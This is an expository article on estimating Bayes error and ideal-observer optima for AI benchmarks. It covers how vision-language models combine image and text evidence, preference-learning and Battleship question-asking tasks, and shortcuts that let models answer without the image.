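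One dataset in the study, similar to the conference example, covers 32,829 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It uses the reviewers' average rating as the score and the final decision as the answer. Ushio and colleagues interpret the Bayes error as the chance that the best possible reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. But the recorded answers are the conference's own decisions, which may be mistaken, so the estimate is better understood as a measure of how predictable those decisions are. It also assumes that the average rating ranks papers correctly, and someone who read the papers and the reviews might predict the decisions better.

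Nobody knows the true Bayes error of such data, so the researchers checked the estimators with a procedure called FeeBee, which reverses a known share of the recorded answers and tests whether the estimate rises as it should. If the Bayes error is 10% and a random 20% of answers are reversed, the new Bayes error is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets, while another common calibration method did far worse on several of them.

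Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to optimise. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a program that never reports one is right 99% of the time. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) adapts the method to estimate the best possible AUC and the lowest possible balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates for the two answers. A program can't score well on either measure by ignoring the rare answer.

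**Label entropy.** Fano's inequality connects the error rate to entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about an answer. Someone who knows a system's answer still needs to learn whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other answers is right. For K possible answers, an error rate e and an entropy of H bits, this gives

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If H is large, e can't be small.

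This limit is often loose. Suppose a text could express any of seven emotions, and annotators split evenly between joy and surprise. The entropy is 1 bit and the best possible error rate is 50%, but Fano's inequality shows only that it is at least 15%, because a different text can have the same entropy and a much lower error rate. If 85% of annotators choose joy and the rest spread evenly over the other six emotions, the entropy is also about 1 bit, but the best possible error rate is 15%. A tester who knows the full spread of answers can calculate the best possible error rate exactly. For yes-or-no questions, both methods give the same result.

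Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, reports both kinds of limit for GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With so few labels, annotators often agree by chance, which makes estimates of the entropy and the Bayes error too low, while careless labels add disagreement and push the estimates up.

In Inoshita's study, the estimated Bayes error with seven emotion categories ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the correction for small numbers. The main classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so it could have been anywhere from 13 points above the optimum to already there. Inoshita also tried to correct for careless labels, and across all combinations of corrections, the unavoidable share of the classifier's errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. After further checks, the only claim that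 held up was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

Even that figure applies only to predicting a randomly chosen annotator's label, not to identifying what the writer of the text was feeling.

### Training a network to act as the ideal observer

A tester can approximate the optimum by training a neural network on a very large number of degraded inputs and measuring its performance, instead of estimating probabilities from labels. A flexible enough network that minimises log loss on unlimited data would learn the posterior probabilities, but in practice the method's success depends on the task.

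Fabian Reith and Brian Wandell tested this in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019). They simulated a camera whose only noise was the random arrival of photons, so they could calculate the ideal observer's performance exactly. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network of the time, to detect one pattern at a time at each contrast level, and measured how much contrast it needed.

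The network's sensitivity was on average 2.9% below the ideal observer's for stripes and 5.9% below for faces. It was 70% below when the researchers scrambled the pixels of a striped pattern. Because d' is roughly proportional to contrast in this task, these figures correspond to efficiencies of about 94%, 89% and 9%.

Scrambling makes no difference to the ideal observer, which weighs the evidence from each pixel separately and adds it up. ResNet-18 begins with small filters that detect the same local patterns everywhere in the image, and a scrambled image has few such patterns. ResNet-18 had similar trouble with irregular textures. A much simpler linear classifier did far worse than ResNet-18 on stripes and faces but better on the scrambled pattern.

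The amount of training mattered as well. The network needed between 100,000 and 300,000 examples to match the ideal observer on stripes. With too few, a tester would have underestimated the optimum even for a pattern that suits the network. The choice of network also matters, since two other networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, were only about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer.

Researchers in medical imaging use networks in this way to judge scanners. They first check a network on a simple task whose optimum can be calculated, such as finding a known lesion against a known background. They then train it on varied, realistic anatomy, where the optimum can't be calculated. If the network detects lesions better from the scanner's raw measurements than from the finished images, the software that produces the images has probably lost information or made it harder to use. Doing well on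 the simple task is some evidence that the network will also do well on realistic anatomy, but Reith and Wandell's results show that a network can match the optimum on one pattern and fall far short of it on another.

The choice of observer can reverse a comparison with people. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues, 2024) compared a neural network, simpler linear observers and twelve radiologists on simulated breast scans. A standard linear observer was about as accurate as the network when it knew where a lesion might be, but much less accurate when it had to search the whole scan, because it mistook normal anatomy for lesions. In two of the search conditions, finding tiny calcium deposits in single slices and finding larger masses in stacks of slices, the network matched or beat the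 radiologists but the linear observer did not. Using the linear observer as the optimum would have set the limit too low in these conditions.

### Why the best known model gives only a lower bound

Any system's expected accuracy is a lower bound on Bayes accuracy. Suppose the best known model reads 80% of a set of blurred medicine labels correctly, and the model under test reads 72%. Leaving aside sampling error and leaked answers, at least 8 percentage points of the tested model's errors are avoidable. If a new model reads 85%, this minimum rises to 13 points, although neither the labels nor the tested model has changed. If the tested model is the best known, we can't tell from this comparison how much it could improve.

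To establish an upper limit, the tester needs an argument about the input. If a blur turns "15 mg" and "75 mg" into identical pixels, no observer can tell them apart from the image alone.

*The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reference that looks like an optimum but is really a lower bound. Many vision-language models convert an image into a limited number of pieces, so they lose small details when the image is very large. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-30B, an openly available model, 150 questions about huge aerial and satellite photographs and let it zoom in on parts of them. It answered 45.1% correctly with ordinary zooming and 54.7% with the best search method.

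They then replaced the search with crops that people had chosen to show the relevant area, and the model's accuracy rose to 68.0%. All the detail in the crops is also in the full photographs, so failure to find or enlarge the right area accounts for at least 13 points of the shortfall with the best search method.

Liu and colleagues call this condition an "oracle", but they say it doesn't represent perfect answering. Their search method assumes that the model acts as an ideal observer once the target is in clear view, and the 32% of answers that are still wrong contradict that assumption. In one crop, four light orange structures are plainly visible, but the model counted three. Other errors may have different causes, such as an ambiguous question, so a perfect reader might not score 100%. But at least some of the errors are avoidable, so the optimum is above 68.0%.

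A separate test on 50 questions about positions shows how fixing one weakness can expose another. When the search began from a single suggested area, the model got 25 questions wrong, and the right area was missing from the candidates in all 25. When the search began from nine areas, only seven errors were of this kind. But accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%, because in 13 cases the model now had a relevant crop and still gave the wrong answer.

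## How close do current models come to the optimum?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared general-purpose AI models with a calculated optimum or an approximation of one. Three tested how models combine an image with a text, and two tested how models learn a user's preferences and choose questions. The best models beat people at several of these tasks but usually fell short of the optimum. Most of the models were small, though, and the larger ones are now old.

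### How an ideal observer combines two sources

Suppose an observer has to choose between two answers, A and B, using an image I and a document T. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(A | I, T) / P(B | I, T) = [P(I, T | A) / P(I, T | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

This becomes much simpler if the image and the document are independent given the answer. That means that once we know the answer, an error in the image tells us nothing about errors in the document. P(I, T | A) is then P(I | A) · P(T | A), and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

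log-odds from both = image evidence + document evidence + prior log-odds

Image evidence here means log [P(I | A) / P(I | B)], and document evidence has the same form.

For example, suppose a photograph shows either a horse or a cow, and both are equally common. The photograph is sharp and favours "horse" by 99 to 1, while its caption favours "cow" by 19 to 1. In natural logarithms, these odds are 4.6 for "horse" and 2.9 for "cow". The difference of 1.7 favours "horse" by about 5 to 1, so the ideal observer follows the image. If blur weakens the photograph until it favours "horse" by only 3 to 2, or 0.4, the difference becomes 2.5 in favour of "cow", or about 13 to 1. The ideal observer then follows the caption and is right 93% of the time, while a model that kept following the image would be right 7% of the time.

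Testers usually measure a model's log-odds with each source alone, and both measurements include the prior. If horses were four times as common as cows, the blurred photograph alone would give odds of 6 to 1 for "horse", and the caption alone would give 19 to 4 for "cow". Adding the two log-odds would make "horse" slightly more likely, only because the prior counts twice. Subtracting the prior once gives the correct odds, about 3 to 1 for "cow".

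The same reasoning explains why the earlier example weighted two estimates of a length by one over their variances. Suppose two readings x₁ and x₂ have independent bell-curve errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and all true values are equally likely beforehand. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a true value s is

−(s − x₁)² / 2σ₁² − (s − x₂)² / 2σ₂²

which is highest at

s = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

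Log-odds need no such weights, because an unreliable source already supplies log-odds close to zero.

### Documents that contradict the picture

*The Illusion of Grounding* (November 2026) applies the log-odds rule to four open vision-language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its benchmark, GIB-200K, has 200,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs. Every model answered the same 2,000 of them. In the conflict test, the researchers replaced the right answer in a document with a plausible wrong one.

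They measured each model's log-odds with the image alone, with the document and a blank grey image, with both, and with neither. The log-odds with neither source give the prior, which they subtracted from the other three. They then fitted the equation

combined evidence = w_I · image evidence + w_T · document evidence

An ideal observer gives each source a weight of 1. Ordinary regression would underestimate the weights because the evidence measurements are noisy. The researchers therefore asked each question with the options in both orders and used the differences to estimate the noise and correct for it. In simulations with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6, ordinary regression gave average estimates of 0.45 and 1.20, and the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

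| Model | Image weight | Document weight | Document weight / image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.937 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.229 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.322 |

The ratio in the last column shows which source the model overweights. The sharp photograph favours "horse" by 99 to 1, so an ideal observer would switch to "cow" once the caption favoured it by more than that. InternVL3 would switch only if the caption favoured "cow" by about 860 to 1, while LLaVA-0.5B would switch at 32 to 1. An unbalanced ratio therefore changes the answer only when the two sources are fairly close in strength. If both weights are too low by the same factor, the model still chooses the right answer but with too little confidence.

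The weights are also only averages. The ideal sum explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in combined evidence, including 51% for Qwen2-VL, whose ratio was closest to 1.

When a photograph shows a horse and the document names a cow, a model that answers "cow" may be following the document, or it may tend to answer "cow" whatever it sees. To tell these apart, the researchers paired each such question with a reversed one, in which the photograph shows a cow and the document names a horse. A model that follows documents will switch to "horse", while a model that prefers "cow" will repeat its answer. Over 816 pairs, LLaVA-1.6 followed the document both times in 41% of pairs, followed the image both times in 19%, and repeated its answer in 41%. Without the reversed questions, about half of the repeated answers would have counted as following the document, and the model would have seemed to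 follow documents about 61% of the time. Repeating an answer isn't always a mistake, because an ideal observer would do so if both sources were weak and one answer was much more common.

This study uses the own-evidence optimum, so a model that finds a false document very convincing can weigh its evidence perfectly and still be wrong. When the document was false, the four models abandoned 35% to 71% of the answers they had got right with a truthful document. That is a serious weakness in practice, but it doesn't show how far the models were from the input optimum. An observer who knew that every document in the conflict test was false would never follow one, but the researchers did not tell the models how often documents were false, and without that figure there is no single best level of trust.

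The models did use documents when the image was heavily blurred. Given a truthful document, they were right 95% to 97% of the time, and relying on the image alone would have lowered their accuracy by 47 to 53 points. But when the image was sharp and the truthful document came with 20 false ones, accuracy fell to between 20% and 49%, and relying on the image alone would have raised it by 24 to 48 points. A fixed rule to trust the image would therefore help in the second case but greatly reduce accuracy in the first.

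### A biased Bayesian observer

Many models seem to prefer text to images, which a 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text". In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) asked whether such models overweight text or get stronger evidence from it. They paired each of 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and street scenes with an image and a passage that support different answers. They blurred the images at six levels and replaced words in the passages at six levels, up to every word, which gave 36 combinations.

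Their model of the observer rests on two assumptions. One is that the vision-language model treats text and image as independent given the answer. The other is that it multiplies each kind of evidence by a fixed weight, which may differ from 1:

combined log-odds = β_T · text evidence + β_V · image evidence + prior log-odds

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the log-odds for new questions where both were degraded. The table shows the R² of the predictions from four rules, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

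| Model | Follow the more confident source | Add the evidence with weights of 1 | Add it with fitted weights | Fitted weights plus an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the images, and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them. So the models do combine the two sources in a fairly stable way, but it differs from the ideal sum.

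The results also explain why models appear to favour text. With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the passage states the answer while the image needs interpreting. On street scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.675 times the weight of images, but the text supplied 2.88 times as much evidence, so it had 1.94 times the image's overall influence despite the model's bias towards images. Training this model to give text less weight would increase that bias.

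Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are optimal. Like *The Illusion of Grounding*, their study uses the own-evidence optimum.

### Are the image and the text really independent?

The interaction column in the table tests the independence assumption. An interaction term would let the text's influence depend on what the image shows. Adding one improved R² by at most 0.001, so the models seem to treat the sources as independent.

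Whether the sources are independent is a separate question. Suppose someone writes a caption based only on the same blurred photograph that the model receives, and the photograph and the caption each favour "horse" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, but the right odds are still 4 to 1 because the caption adds no information.

When two sources share some of their errors, the ideal weights fall in between. If the sources are equally reliable and have bell-curve errors with correlation ρ, the ideal observer gives the log-odds from each a weight of 1 / (1 + ρ). A correlation of 0.4 makes both weights 0.71, close to those of Qwen2-VL. Weights below 1 could therefore suit a model whose sources often share errors, as captions and photographs on the internet probably do. In these two studies, the researchers altered images and texts separately, so such weights would have had no benefit.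 Measurement noise may also explain some of the shortfall in Barua and colleagues' weights, since most of the weights rose when they fitted averages over many questions instead of individual answers.

### Estimating lengths and distances

Ma and colleagues allowed for correlated errors in BayesBench (December 2025), which adapts four tasks from experiments on human perception. Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For all tasks except the conversation, the models received a text version, an image or both. The benchmark's efficiency ratio is

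efficiency ratio = error of the reference / error of the model

The reference is a weighted average of the model's own answers from text alone and from the image alone, so it is again an own-evidence optimum. A ratio below 1 means the model combines text and image less well than the reference does.

Ma and colleagues averaged the ratios for two references. The simpler one weights each source by one over the variance of the model's answers. It doesn't use the true values, so it can mistake answers that hardly vary for precise ones. The other corrects systematic errors first and takes correlation into account. For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight of the first is

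w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Correlation between errors can change the weights a lot. In the earlier length example, the model's image estimate got a weight of 20%, assuming independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, its weight would be zero.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and images inefficiently. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image, where 1 is the error of always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors were independent, the image should get a weight of only about 0.25%. Even a weight of 10% would roughly double the error, to 0.022. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini's answers depended too much on the image. Even a small absolute error can look large beside a nearly perfect reference, but a user who added a poor picture to a complete description could still get a worse answer.

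Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, beat the reference. This is possible because the reference is optimal only among weighted averages of the separate answers. Ma and colleagues predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better with a more flexible formula, which suggests that the model combined the two sources in some way other than a weighted average.

BayesBench also has a consistency score, which tests whether models rely more on what they expect when they should. An observer with noisy readings should move its estimates towards the values that are common in the task:

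estimate = (1 − w) · reading + w · expected value

The researchers made five changes that should increase w, including blurring the image, telling the model that the data are noisy, and showing it more of the previous trials. For each change, a model gets one point if w rises or stays the same and loses one if w falls. It gets no points if w exceeds 0.9, because its answers then barely depend on the input. Over three tasks, the score can range from −15 to 15.

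GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9, although it combined text and images badly. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a model that moves slightly towards the best weight gets as much credit as one that reaches it.

### Learning a user's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured models against an exact input optimum. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which flight the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

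Qiu and colleagues' flight-recommendation task has 624 possible users, each with different preferences. The ideal observer, which they call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all users as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. After five rounds, people reached 47% and eight language models reached between 37% and 58%. The best model beat people, but its accuracy after five rounds only matched the Bayesian Assistant's after one.

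Some of this shortfall probably comes from wrong priors. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models shown the results of coin flips roughly followed Bayes' rule, and that their errors came mainly from badly calibrated priors. A prior can cause errors even when the input fully determines the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30, but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

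Priors can't explain every departure from the optimum, though. An ideal observer that treats a set of examples as interchangeable will reach the same conclusion whatever order they come in, but language models' predictions can change with the order, as *Everything Is Prediction* points out.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The models' accuracy after five rounds rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the users' actual choices raised it only to 53–62%, probably because early in a conversation the right answer often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the available information. The training also helped with hotels, where accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66%, and with real products in a simulated online shop.

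When 500 real people replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well from the start, though they still didn't improve over the rounds. Many people want cheap flights, so the prior that had hurt the models with simulated users was now useful. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses even beat the Bayesian Assistant, which wrongly assumed that users always choose according to their preferences. The Bayesian Assistant is optimal only for users like the simulated ones, so a tester who used it as the limit for real customers would set the limit too low.

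### Choosing what to ask

In the tasks so far, the information was fixed. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) let players gather information themselves in a version of Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8 by 8 board. A player can fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner up to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a ship in row A.

A good question is one whose answer the player can't predict. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, the expected information in bits is

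information = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A question with even odds then provides 0.531 bits, the most possible, and one with a 10% chance of "yes" provides 0.21 bits. There are about a billion possible boards, so the researchers estimated p from a sample of boards that fitted the answers so far.

The researchers compared 42 people with three language models. They also built a program that gets several possible questions from a language model, chooses the most informative one, and calculates whether to ask it and where to shoot. The targeting score in the table rewards players for finding every ship without wasting shots, and a perfect score is 1.

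| Player | Information per question | Questions | Shots | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 bits | 8.2 | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Calculated shots, no questions | none | 0 | 28.8 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 bits | 14.1 | 36.6 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 bits | 8.0 | 22.8 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o with the program | 0.513 bits | 15.0 | 20.1 | 0.782 |

People asked about eight questions per game and did no better than a program that asked none but always fired at the most probable square. GPT-5 clearly beat them, and its questions provided 89% of the possible information. But GPT-4o, a much weaker model, did even better when a program made its choices, so GPT-5 was below the optimum. How far below is unknown, because that program looks only one step ahead and planning a whole game perfectly would take far too much computation.

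GPT-5's remaining weakness may lie more in asking too few questions than in reasoning about the board. When the program chose the questions and shots but GPT-5 decided when to ask, its targeting score barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.722. GPT-5 used about half of its 15 questions, while GPT-4o with the full program used nearly all of them. Questions did not count as shots, so unused questions were wasted. But the instructions told the models to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" and did not say that questions carried no penalty, so a player who assumed one might sensibly ask fewer. As with the lamp, the optimum depends on the payoff, and the models may have assumed a different payoff from the one used to score them.

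### Do larger and newer models come closer?

Barua and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger versions of three models. If size alone brought models closer to the ideal balance, the ratio of text weight to image weight would move towards 1.

| Model family | Ratio in the smaller version | Ratio in the larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion parameters) | 1.06 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
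| Gemma3 (4 and 12 billion) | 0.96 to 1.27 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 and 9 billion) | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The larger Qwen2.5-VL was almost perfectly balanced, but the larger Gemma3 gave more weight to images and Qwen3.5 hardly changed. These models are all small, so the results are weak evidence about much bigger ones.

*The Illusion of Grounding* tests a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 60.2% when the document was false, and it abandoned 34% of its correct answers, about the same share as InternVL3. This shows that a newer model can still be misled by false documents. The researchers could not calculate its weights because Google's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities, so the result does not show whether the model weighs its own evidence badly.

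The flight study tested models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and BayesBench tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. None of the five studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores don't establish the limits of current models. ProbabilityBench tested more recent models, but the models had to infer the rules of each simulated world from examples.

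Longer reasoning could also change the results. Ma and colleagues turned it off where they could, to study the models' immediate estimates. Qiu and colleagues found that asking their models to reason step by step barely helped, but they did not test models trained specifically to reason. In Barua and colleagues' study, the model's answer after reasoning matched the one its measured log-odds favoured in 75% to 82% of the cases where swapping the order of the options did not change its choice. A bias in the log-odds is therefore a fairly good but imperfect guide to the model's final answer.

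## What should count as available information?

The Bayes accuracy for a photograph depends on choices about what the ideal observer knows beforehand, which clues it may use, where its input begins and how much calculation it can do. A critic can therefore object that an ideal observer is no more objective than a human reference.

Human accuracy also depends on the tester's decisions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. People were right 66.9% of the time when they glimpsed the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time. Of 101 benchmark reports the researchers checked, only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants.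 Anyone calculating an optimum has to make such decisions, but may still make them badly.

### Answers that do not need the picture

Vision-language models can answer many questions about images they have not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five smaller models averaged 51.2% without images on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams.

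Luck explains only part of this. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses without them would keep 71% of its accuracy (50/70). But on the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, GPT-5.1 was right 48% of the time without images and 76% with them.

An ideal observer would also use the wording of the question. Someone who reads "How tall is the refrigerator?" can give a fairly good answer without looking, because refrigerators vary little in height. A right answer without the image is therefore not a fault in itself. The image's contribution is Bayes accuracy with the image and the question minus Bayes accuracy with the question alone. But an observer can't justify describing an image it never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about missing images, leading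 models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

Blurred pictures raise the same problem. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until nobody could make out the outlines of objects, and tested three small open models at each step. On RePOPE, which asks whether a photograph contains a particular object, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and 93.3% of those were correct.

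An answer that never changes is exactly as accurate on the blurred picture as on the sharp one, so the 93.3% shows only that these answers were about as accurate as the others to begin with. It doesn't show that the models didn't need the picture for half of the questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the figure reflects which answers remain in the group.

Suppose the right answer to half of the questions is "no". A model is 93% accurate on sharp pictures but says "no" whenever it can't see the object, so under heavy blur it always says "no". Its accuracy then falls to 50%, but half of its answers never change, and 93% of those are right. This model depends entirely on the picture, yet its results look much like those on RePOPE.

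The models' average accuracy over all 42,078 questions tells us more.

| Model | Sharp image | Strongest blur | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

An ideal observer never does worse with a blurred picture than with none, because it can ignore the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did 3.7 points worse with blurred pictures than with none, so at least that much of its loss was avoidable.

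### Telling sound inference from neglect

A model neglects the picture if its answer stays the same even though the picture contains enough information to change it. A tester can check for this by keeping the question fixed and changing what the picture shows. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the number of things to count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures but in only six of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138, it repeated its original answer when shown the edited version.

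Even this result could mean either that the model neglects the picture or that it starts from an unsuitable prior. If one ostrich photograph in a million showed three legs, and a picture favoured three legs over two by 10,000 to 1, the odds would still favour "two" by 100 to 1. That prior suits ordinary photographs, but it is badly wrong for a test in which half of the pictures are edited. A tester who wants to measure neglect should tell the model how common the edits are. If the model still answers "two", an unsuitable prior is a much less likely explanation.

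In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to replace the object in question with something unrelated, so the right answer to "Is there a baseball glove?" became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The altered pictures shifted them further towards "yes" than no picture did, so they were using something in the pictures, probably the surrounding scene, such as a baseball field. That would be sensible if something hid the glove, but not if the picture clearly shows another object in its place.

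In another experiment, the researchers blacked out only the area inside the object's outline. Answering "yes" is harder to fault there, because the outline and the scene are still evidence.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares answers to the same question with the right picture, a blank one and an unrelated one of the same kind. With the blank picture, a sound observer would rely on the question's wording and be suitably unsure. With the right picture, its probabilities would move towards what the picture shows, even if its answer stayed the same. A photograph of an ordinary ostrich might raise its confidence in "two" from 99% to 99.99%. Some tests, such as the one in *Mirage Probes* (2026), compare a model's responses with and without the image to identify answers that don't depend on it. Such tests should compare probabilities as well as answers, or testers may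 conclude that a model ignored an image when the image confirmed its answer.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. On MMMU-Pro, this left 428 of 1,730 questions. If three models guessed independently among four options, luck alone would remove 58% of the questions.

The filter also creates a new bias. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, it lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions are those the model got wrong when guessing from the wording, so expectations that usually help it now lower its score. Asadi and colleagues therefore say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

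Balancing the questions avoids this bias. If each question appears equally often with a picture that makes the answer "yes" and one that makes it "no", a model given only the wording can do no better than chance. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces balanced test sets back to 2017. Other tests get a similar result by asking questions whose wording reveals little about the answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos but 6.6% without them.

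### Clues the designers did not intend

An ideal observer for a dataset uses everything that predicts the recorded answers, including patterns the designers created by accident. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

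To measure such patterns, the researchers split a test into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. The training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. It made no difference on MMMU, so GPT-4o probably relies on general knowledge when it correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images.

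A tester has good reason to treat these two cases differently, because knowing how tall refrigerators are is useful in any kitchen, while knowing that the answer is usually "2" helps only on VSI-Bench.

A stronger text-only model might find more patterns, so Brown and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound. An ordinary test without images can miss even more. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading vision-language models, as well as radiologists by more than 10% on average. The dataset's optimum must be at least as high as that model's score, but a radiologist's shortfall from that optimum is weak evidence of how well the radiologist reads X-rays.

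Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, one where 80% of patients are ill and one where 20% are. Each scan has a visible mark identifying the hospital. The scan also contains one useful sign, which appears in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. The mark gives odds of 4 to 1 and the sign only 3 to 1, so the sign can never outweigh the mark. The ideal observer therefore answers "ill" for every patient from the first hospital and "healthy" for every patient from the second, and is right 80% of the time without using the sign. A model that ignores the mark and reads the sign perfectly is right 75% of the time, so it appears to have a Bayes gap of 5 points.

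At a third hospital, where half the patients are ill and there is no informative mark, reading the sign is the best anyone can do.

Cropping out the mark would solve the problem here, but some unwanted information can't be cropped out, such as the information about race that networks found in chest X-rays. The tester can instead define the optimum for a population in which the unwanted attribute doesn't predict the answer, and select or weight the test cases to match. This still lets the observer use the attribute to interpret other clues, such as an organ whose normal size differs between groups. Whether to permit that depends on the purpose of the test and can't be settled by calculation.

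A benchmark shouldn't exclude a clue just because people can't perceive it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image datasets contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. They took each training picture, chose a new label at random, and changed the pixels very slightly so that an existing classifier gave the picture that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

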